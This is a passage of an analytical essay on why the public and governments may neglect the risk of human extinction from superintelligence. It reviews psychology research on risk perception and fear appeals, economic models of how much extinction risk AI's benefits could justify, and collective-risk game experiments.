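People can learn about a rare danger from a description, such as "one chance in ten", or from experience, by seeing how often it happens. Hertwig and colleagues (2004) compared the two in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. In one problem, participants chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64 percent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons and watching the outcomes.

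Small samples explain much of this. Someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the large loss, and may conclude that the option is safe. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) reviewed many such experiments and confirmed the gap, though its size varied with the type of choice.

With most dangers, people correct their misjudgments through longer experience. People in a town that has never flooded will eventually learn about floods, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Suppose the chance of extinction were 1 percent a year. Humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century, and the survivors couldn't tell from their survival alone whether there had been any danger. People can learn from smaller accidents, but only if those accidents have the same causes as the disaster they fear.

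This does not quite explain why people would neglect extinction from AI. Nearly everyone knows of that danger only from descriptions, and in the laboratory people who read a description gave rare events more weight. Weber (2006), writing about climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argued that statistical descriptions don't produce the dread that moves people to act. Experience can also outweigh a description. Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) found that people who had both the stated odds and feedback from their own choices relied mainly on the feedback. Somebody who has read one warning about AI and used a chatbot harmlessly a thousand times may likewise rely on the experience. The comparison is plausible, but using a chatbot doesn't expose anyone to the risk of superintelligence, and the experiments involved small sums of money.

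### Distance in time

A danger may also seem less pressing because it seems far off. In surveys from 2006 and 2009 that Schubert and colleagues cite, most of those who expected humanity to go extinct thought it would take at least 500 years. Part of the effect is discounting, the preference for a benefit now over the same benefit later. According to construal-level theory, people also think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, socially distant, or unlikely. For example, they might think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but think about what to wear if the wedding is tomorrow. Writers on climate change have used the theory to explain why a distant disaster fails to alarm people.

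The theory has done badly in its largest test. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants. Participants imagined actions that were near or distant and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For distance in time, an original study had found a large effect of 0.92 standard deviations, but the new estimate was 0.08. For distance in space, the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and for unlikely events the new estimate was 0.03. Social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly, contrary to the theory, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for how pleasant the descriptions were.

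Defenders of the theory dispute the test. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply, attributes the test's result to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing ways of suggesting distance. It reports that a reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment both found an effect of distance in time. Those objections may be right, but an effect that depends so heavily on how carefully the experiment is run is a weak basis for explaining how governments treat superintelligence.

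The argument also doesn't address the question here, because Calderon and colleagues measured how abstractly people think, not how much they care. The best evidence on concern comes from research on climate change. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change Is Overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) found that many people already see climate change as close, and that making it seem closer does not reliably lead them to do more about it. The claim that people see the risk from AI as distant is an inference, and it is weaker than it used to be, because researchers give even odds that machines will outperform people at every task by 2042, when many of the people hearing the warning expect to be alive.

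### Underestimating fast growth

People may believe in a danger and still misjudge how soon it will arrive. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over successive years, and asked for its value five years later. The index grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year, so the correct answer was roughly 22,000. Typical guesses were less than a tenth of that.

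People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth is among the better-supported effects in this section. Researchers have found it in judgements about savings, debt and epidemics, and it can affect what people are willing to give up. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans tended to think cases were growing by a steady amount. Correcting the mistake increased their support for social distancing.

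Applying the bias to AI also requires assuming that the relevant abilities grow exponentially and will keep doing so. AI researchers have repeatedly moved their forecast dates earlier. The bias would cause this, but so would any unexpectedly fast progress. Growth in test scores also doesn't measure growth in danger. People who have learned to expect exponential growth can then overestimate it, since epidemics and many technologies spread rapidly for a time and then slow down.

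### Whether one worry crowds out another

Weber also popularised the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. She drew on a study of Argentine farmers who worried less about politics as they grew more worried about the climate, although the political risks had not diminished.

The pandemic provided a much larger test of the idea that worry about one danger reduces worry about others, and researchers found little support for it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British people before and during the pandemic and found that their concern about climate change had held up. Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that people who worried more about the virus also tended to worry more about the climate. Attention did seem limited, because people searched for and discussed climate change less while the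 virus dominated the news. People can therefore stay worried about a danger for years while hardly thinking about it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about harms AI is already doing, such as bias and disinformation, which still worried them more. This is direct evidence against a long-standing complaint from critics of extinction warnings, that the warnings distract the public from immediate harms.

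## When fear leads to action

Most of what psychologists know about how fear leads to action comes from research on fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to try to get people to act. A campaign that shows a smoker's diseased lungs is a fear appeal, and so is a warning that AI could end humanity.

### How fear can lead to denial

*Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), by the communication researcher Kim Witte, proposed an influential account of why some fear appeals fail. Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) explains that people who receive a warning first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing. In 1988, for example, American health authorities advised some 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The test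 was simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they underestimated the harm and assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

If the threat seems serious, people then judge efficacy, meaning whether an available action works and whether they are able to take it. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will use it. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help can only try to feel less afraid. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that whoever warned them is manipulating them. Witte calls using the sunscreen "danger control" and responses that reduce only the fear "fear control".

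In this model, the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear. They switch to controlling their fear at the "critical point", where the threat begins to seem greater than their ability to avert it. For someone with moderate confidence in the remedy, making a warning more frightening makes it more effective up to that point, after which it stops working.

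Suppose a citizen reads that AI may kill everyone, including her. If she thinks it will never happen, she does nothing, for the reasons discussed earlier. If she believes it, she looks for something to do. She can sign a petition or write to her representative in a few minutes, so she knows she is able to act. But one signature will almost certainly not change the law, and a law in her country would not stop a company in another. Witte's model predicts that she will put the subject out of her mind or conclude that the warning is hype.

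Vinge predicted that fear would not stop AI development. People who believe this could give up trying to stop it, and if enough of them did, they would help make his prediction true.

A campaigner can try to avoid this by asking for a particular measure and explaining how it would reduce the danger. People who live near a hazard seem to want this kind of information. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. A poll near two French nuclear plants found that only 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know what would protect them if one happened.

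Witte's model fits politics less well than it fits personal precautions such as wearing sunscreen. She listed nuclear fallout and DNA technology as dangers with high threat and low efficacy. When people live near a reactor, she counted both angry protest and ignoring the reactor as fear control. But if only governments can limit a danger, protest may be the most effective response available to a citizen.

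This model also explains inaction too easily after the fact. If a worried public does nothing, either the threat seemed too small or efficacy seemed too low, and we can't tell which unless somebody has measured both. The survey of Americans described earlier suggests that most people don't regard the risk of extinction as hopeless, but they may still think they can do nothing about it themselves.

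### Whether frightening messages work

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

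Messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, as Witte would expect. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even without such a statement. Highly frightening messages also did no worse than moderately frightening ones. Both results count against the idea that too much fear usually produces denial. However, only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid participants felt, so the analysis is better evidence about what frightening messages do than about why they do it.

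Some researchers think this average is misleading. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did afterwards. In the six experiments that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations, and greater efficacy changed it only when the threat was high, by 0.71. This supports Witte's view that people need both, but six experiments are not many.

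Few studies of fear appeals measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear changed people's attitudes more than their intentions. Only one, by Sato and Takasaki, checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus made no difference.

Denial is therefore a possible response to a frightening warning, but probably not the usual one. It is harder to say whether a warning about AI would lead to sustained action. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work better when they recommend something people do once than when they recommend something people must keep doing. A warning may therefore be better at getting people to sign a petition than at sustaining a campaign for an international agreement, which could take years. Much of this research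 also concerns health risks that people can reduce for themselves, whereas nobody can reduce their risk from superintelligence by acting alone.

### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, because one person can do very little about it alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a gloomy illustrated message that said climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought and warned of terrors within a young adult's lifetime. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

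The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a climate message on social media. To measure effort, they offered participants up to eight pages of a dull task, searching through 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page a participant completed, the researchers paid for a real tree.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share a post by 12.1 percent, more than any other approach. But people who had seen it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change. The message seems to have made people more willing to speak but less willing to make an effort, since sharing a post takes seconds and planting the trees took time and concentration.

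Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that thinking about the consequences of climate change may have discouraged participants by making planting a few trees seem futile. But the approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and the tree task came at the end, so participants may have just wanted to finish. When the researchers adjusted for how long each approach took, some of the negative effects remained, and five of the other approaches now appeared to increase planting.

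One approach described collective action that had worked, such as the effort to restore the ozone layer, to convince people that they could make a difference. It increased support for climate policies among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately. But none of the eleven approaches in the main analysis, including this one, got more trees planted.

A later experiment was more encouraging about fear. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) assigned 7,624 American adults who believed in climate change to one of 17 exercises or to a control group. Intentions to act increased most among participants who imagined themselves in a bad future caused by people's failure to address climate change. These participants also became more afraid and angrier. They intended to do more on their own, such as driving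 less, and more with others, such as volunteering or contacting representatives.

The participants' answers don't fit Witte's model neatly. Imagining the bad future did not make them think their actions would have more impact. Telling people how much various actions reduce emissions did, but it did not increase their intentions to act. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about impact may be neither necessary nor sufficient for motivating people. A defender of the model could reply that the imagined future was preventable, so the exercise already implied that action would work. The experiment also measured only intentions, and people can easily say they intend to drive less without doing so.

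### Testing messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

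Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest, coming last or second to last in most demographic groups, although 18-to-24-year-olds placed it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, and advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the method only ranks messages against each other. People have to choose a most and a least compelling message even if all four would lead them to sign a petition, or none would. A message's rank therefore doesn't show whether it persuades anyone. To find out whether a message leads to action, researchers would have to compare what people did after seeing it with what people did who hadn't seen it.

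Each theme's score also depends on how well the researchers wrote its three messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which someone said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that participants chose the other two as best about as often as worst.

Even job loss, the most popular theme, may not produce political action. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk of losing them to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. If they did demand action, a government could pay for retraining, which would not slow the development of superintelligence.

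The researchers are also campaigners. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper's purpose is to find ways to mobilise the public. This did not obviously bias them against warnings about extinction, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But they ran the test to confirm advice they had already drawn from psychology and an earlier survey.

Internet search data provides some evidence that does not depend on asking people which message they prefer. Searches for "AI extinction" remained very low after the prominent warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This fits the idea that a concrete harm attracts more attention than an abstract one, though searching for a topic, like stating a preference, is not a political act.

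The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, described in the previous section, are a better test of whether people dismiss warnings about extinction, because the researchers randomly assigned the headlines people read. The warnings raised concern about catastrophe, but the experiments did not test whether that concern lasts or leads to action.

### Whether thoughts of death make people defensive

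Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor performance of existential risk partly through terror management theory. According to this theory, thinking about death makes people anxious, and they protect themselves by holding more tightly to their existing beliefs and self-esteem. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then catch people's attention but lead most of them to reject it.

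The central experiment behind the theory has not replicated well. Greenberg and colleagues (1994) had American students write about their own death or about something else, then read one essay that praised the United States and another that criticised it. Students who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised their country. Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 4*, with 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants. They did not find the effect, even in laboratories that used a procedure the original researchers had advised on. Defenders of the theory replied that the analysis had departed from its published plan, and that some of the data showed an effect once they excluded laboratories with small samples.

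Studies of fear appeals bear more directly on warnings about AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 studies, 89 of which used messages that mentioned death. The data did not support any of the three predictions they tested from terror management theory, which were that mentioning death helps when the recommended action raises people's self-esteem, backfires when the action lowers it, and works better after a delay.

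The AI message test gives little support to the theory. When Trippenbach and colleagues discussed children and AI with focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. The theme of children was still one of the two best, so thoughts of death don't seem to have put people off. Witte's model may explain the result better, because parents can easily imagine the harm happening to their own child and can do something about it, such as taking the chatbot away.

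### *The Day After*

*The Day After* is evidence against the claim that people reject warnings of mass death. The television film depicts a nuclear attack on Kansas City and its effects on the nearby town of Lawrence. About 100 million people watched it when the American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves include it in a list of films that mobilised the public.

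They argue that it succeeded where warnings about AI have not because people could relate nuclear war to human experience. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many viewers in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, people's response to warnings about AI could change once they have seen AI systems do serious damage.

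But the film may not have changed public opinion much. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast and found little change in their views on nuclear war and defence policy. Some views could not have changed much, because most Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons. As many as a million people had marched against nuclear arms in New York in June 1982.

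The march is better evidence than the film that people will act on a fear of annihilation. The freeze campaign paired a warning of terrible danger with a simple demand, which is roughly what Witte recommends. But the United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze, so a message can draw people to a protest without winning what they demand.

The film may have mattered more because President Reagan saw it. He watched it at Camp David on 10 October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". A president has much more power than an ordinary viewer to reduce the danger of nuclear war, so Witte's model would predict a more active response from him. People who think the film changed history point to Reagan's friendlier tone towards the Soviet Union from January 1984 and to the arms treaty he signed in 1987.

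It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the film. In 1981 Reagan had already proposed eliminating the missiles the treaty covered, and in 1982 he had said that nobody could win a nuclear war. A briefing on American plans for nuclear war also disturbed him in the same autumn that he saw the film. The treaty came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow. In the short run Reagan's policy did not change, and new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany within days of the broadcast.

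In his diary, Reagan concluded from the film that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. He saw no conflict between fearing nuclear weapons and keeping them. A president who came to fear superintelligence might likewise try to stop everyone from building it, or decide it was safest for the United States to build it first.

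## Whether the benefits can outweigh the risk of extinction

Someone who takes seriously the risk that superintelligence might kill everyone could still want it built, because it might also cure most diseases and make everyone rich. A few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk of extinction those benefits could justify. Their answers range from almost none to more than 90 percent, depending mainly on how much people value wealth, longer lives and future generations.

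### Growth in exchange for risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year it runs, and asks how many years people should run it.

Economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year makes people 10 percent richer but carries a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times their consumption. The expected loss is 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the gain, so they should go ahead. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the expected loss would be 12 percent, which is more than the gain, and they should never switch the AI on.

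As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and they will pay more to stay alive. They should stop accepting a 1 percent risk of extinction in exchange for growth once a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain from growth. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. If gamma is 2, well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's assumptions, it equals 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, on a scale where death is zero. Life today then scores 6, life with ten times the consumption scores 6.9, and the ceiling is 7.

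| Gamma | Years of use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

In Jones's model, people with a gamma of 1 should accept a one in three chance of extinction, while those with a gamma of 2 should stop using AI after four and a half years. Jones prefers values above 1, because at 1 or below people should accept any risk short of certain death in return for unlimited wealth. He says he made up the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent to show how the model works.

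### If AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, everyone may die at once, but if they survive, consumption grows faster and the death rate may fall by half.

The table shows the case where gamma is 2. The middle column is total well-being over time, with later years counting for less. People should take the gamble if that total, multiplied by the chance of survival, is more than the 325 they would have without AI.

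| Outcome if humanity survives | Total well-being | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | – |
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth, lives twice as long | 458 | 29.0% |
| Unlimited wealth at once, lives twice as long | 467 | 30.4% |

Unlimited wealth adds little, because it can only raise well-being from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would close much of that gap anyway. Longer lives add far more, because they give people extra years at close to maximum well-being.

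The median AI researcher's estimate of extinction risk, 10 percent, is between the highest risk worth accepting if superintelligence doesn't lengthen lives and the highest worth accepting if it does. So two people who accept that estimate and agree about everything else in the model should disagree about building superintelligence if only one of them expects it to slow ageing.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much weight the future gets. When Jones gives later years much more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction then destroys more value. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This second result depends on the odd assumption that without AI, the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever and humanity would never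 find another way to lengthen lives. If ordinary medicine could double lifespans within a few centuries, people who care about the distant future would have much less reason to risk extinction.

The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, which could lower all of these limits.

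### Whether to wait

People could wait until AI is safer, so they don't have to choose between now and never. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause, and in a corrected version of the code, some delay is best under some assumptions.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, examines the timing in more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If only the life expectancy of people alive today matters, launching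 superintelligence immediately is better than never launching it as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years, the threshold is 33 percent.

Suppose the risk at launch is 20 percent today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If developers launch now, each person has an 80 percent chance of surviving. If they wait a year, the risk falls to 18 percent, but 2.5 percent of people die of other causes in the meantime, so the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is just under 80 percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay in this case at about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, a year's wait raises the chance of survival to nearly 54 percent, and the best delay is over nine years. If it starts at 5 percent, more people die during the wait than the reduction in risk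 saves.

Those figures assume that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as a year now. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the extra centuries are worth less today, while an early death is still nearly as bad as before. The best delay for a 20 percent risk then rises from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, people who discount the future want it sooner, and the best delay falls to zero.

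A person's thousandth year of life may also be worth less than their fiftieth. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He allows for this with a mild adjustment from health economics, which lengthens the best delay in the last case from zero to 1.1 years. Some people hold that about seventy years is a full life and that further years add little. If they are right, developers should wait much longer. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness that usually comes with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

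The value of waiting depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can delay development by at most a year before a rival catches up. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing at full speed brings a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Doing safety research first cuts that to 8 percent if the research is productive enough, but customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have got from AI over five years. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep the monthly risk under the chosen limit without a longer delay.

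Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore often favours developing quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before release. Developers would have to hold back when release looked most profitable. He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by coming too early and making people unwilling to pause again. He also says his results do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

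### Objections to counting only people alive today

Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly attack his decision to count only the welfare of existing people. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic imagined everyone becoming infertile but living happily until they died. Nearly any politician would call that a catastrophe, though it would not shorten the life of anyone now alive. The critic added that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on very slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct if they had.

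Bostrom answered that he would not endorse this way of deciding all things considered, and that he was working out one part of a more complex view. He also thinks governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to weighing everyone who might ever live equally, since they spend much more on the living and leave later generations with large debts. The surveys described earlier partly support him, because most people did not find extinction uniquely bad unless they were reminded of the future. But, as the critic replied, caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist. Even slight concern for them could greatly lower the 97 percent limit.

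The limit is hard to accept even for people alive today. By the same arithmetic, a treatment that killed 96 percent of them and gave the rest 1,400 years of life would be an improvement, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but few people would agree to it. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for hurrying abhorrent. Bostrom's model gives older people more reason to hurry than the young, but Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

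### How much to spend on safety

People who decide that superintelligence is worth the risk still have to decide how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on preventing one death. This figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If a thousand people each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, together they pay $10 million and can expect to save one life.

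At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it is roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year, without counting future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the coronavirus pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though Jones concedes that few people think that response was ideal.

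The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. In his main case, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1 percent, that half of this risk can't be removed, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. He calculates that society should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. When he changes one assumption at a time, the answer ranges from 5.9 to 29.5 percent. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent. In about two-thirds of the simulations, society should spend at least 1 percent. In a third, it should spend nothing, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

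These percentages look too high given his own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In his main case, that spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 draft seems to compare one year's cost with the safety gained from ten years of spending. The abstract of the published chapter makes the weaker claim that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

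A simpler test, which avoids the problem, is whether spending to reduce the risk of extinction is worth its cost. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of the risk if the risk is 1 percent, and less than a hundredth if it is 10 percent.

One percent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. Jones concludes that society is very likely spending too little on AI safety. Checking this requires a good estimate of current spending, which is hard to make because research that makes a model more reliable can count as either safety work or product development.

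### What a government owes its own citizens

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion from the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use. They take published estimates of the risk over the next century from AI (10 percent), engineered pandemics (3 percent) and nuclear war (5 percent). Together, these give about a 17 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

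If a life is valued at $10 million, a programme that removed a thousandth of that risk would be worth $100 to each American, or about $34 billion in total. The superforecasters' much lower estimate of the risk from AI would reduce that value, but many cheap measures would still be worth their cost.

Shulman and Thornley count only the benefit to a country's own citizens and still find that its government should do much more to reduce the risk, which weakens free riding as an excuse for inaction. They also advise against basing policy on the trillions of people who might live in future, because that would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept them.

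A government also faces several dangers at once. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that it may be a mistake to avert several catastrophes even if each would be worth averting on its own. Every expensive project makes people poorer, so they feel the cost of the next one more.

The following example uses invented numbers and the earlier scale, on which life today scores 6 and death scores zero. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and preventing either one costs a fifth of today's consumption. If people prevent neither, their expected score is 0.95 × 0.95 × 6, or 5.42. If they prevent one, consumption falls to 80 percent of today's level, life scores 5.75, and the expected score rises to 5.46. If they prevent both, consumption falls to 60 percent and the score is 5.33, which is worse than preventing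 neither.

A government could therefore be right to leave some risk from AI in place because it is spending heavily to protect against pandemics or nuclear war. It should still take cheap precautions, because a measure that costs a thousandth of income hardly makes the next one harder to bear.

### Which inaction the models can justify

Continuing to develop AI at all is the easiest choice to justify. Someone with a gamma of 2 who puts the risk at 3 percent should accept it for faster growth alone, and someone who puts it at 10 percent should accept it if superintelligence would double lifespans. Developing AI as fast as possible is harder to justify, because it makes sense only if the risk is already low or waiting would do little to reduce it. Neglecting cheap safety work is harder still to justify, because that work is worth its cost even at fairly low estimates of the risk. Most AI researchers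 in the 2023 survey wanted more safety research but not slower progress, and the models can support that combination.

However, they support it only for someone choosing on behalf of everybody. A company keeps much of the profit from a successful launch but bears only a small part of the loss if humanity dies, so it may accept more risk than society should. Personal motives can also lead people to accept more risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger risks. A leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing in time to save them might sincerely judge a launch worthwhile when most of the people it endangers would not.

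## Experiments on groups facing a shared catastrophe

Several companies and governments decide whether humanity builds superintelligence, and what each gains from restraint depends on what the others do. Economists and psychologists have studied a small version of this problem by giving groups money that all the members may lose unless together they pay enough to prevent the loss.

### Paying to prevent a shared loss

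*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the best-known version of this experiment. Six players each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, with no refunds. If the fund reaches €120, players keep whatever money they have left. If the fund falls short, they risk losing all of that money. The researchers set this risk at 90, 50 or 10 percent, and ten groups played at each level.

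If everyone pays a fair share of €20, each player keeps the other €20. The table shows what players could expect to keep if nobody paid, and how many groups reached the target.

| Risk of losing everything | Expected savings if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10 percent, the groups that failed were better off on average than if they had succeeded, so failing to prevent a shared loss isn't always a mistake. When the risk was 90 percent, success was worth five times as much as paying nothing, yet half of the groups still missed the target, mostly by a small amount.

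Those players could see what others paid but couldn't discuss it. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) let players propose a group total before the first and sixth rounds. Missing the target cost everyone 90 percent of their savings for certain, so the expected loss was the same as under a 90 percent risk of losing everything. Every group that knew the target reached it. The proposals may not explain the whole difference, but other evidence suggests that communication helps. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three players pay nothing in the first three rounds while the other three paid the maximum. Groups usually continued this unequal pattern,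 but they succeeded much more often if players could make nonbinding pledges.

### When everyone knows where the danger begins

The economist Scott Barrett argued that fear of a catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game if everyone knows what triggers the catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 German students in groups of ten in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). The students bought poker chips for the group, and the instructions didn't mention the climate.

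Each student had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that they couldn't spend. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each of the ten group members 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

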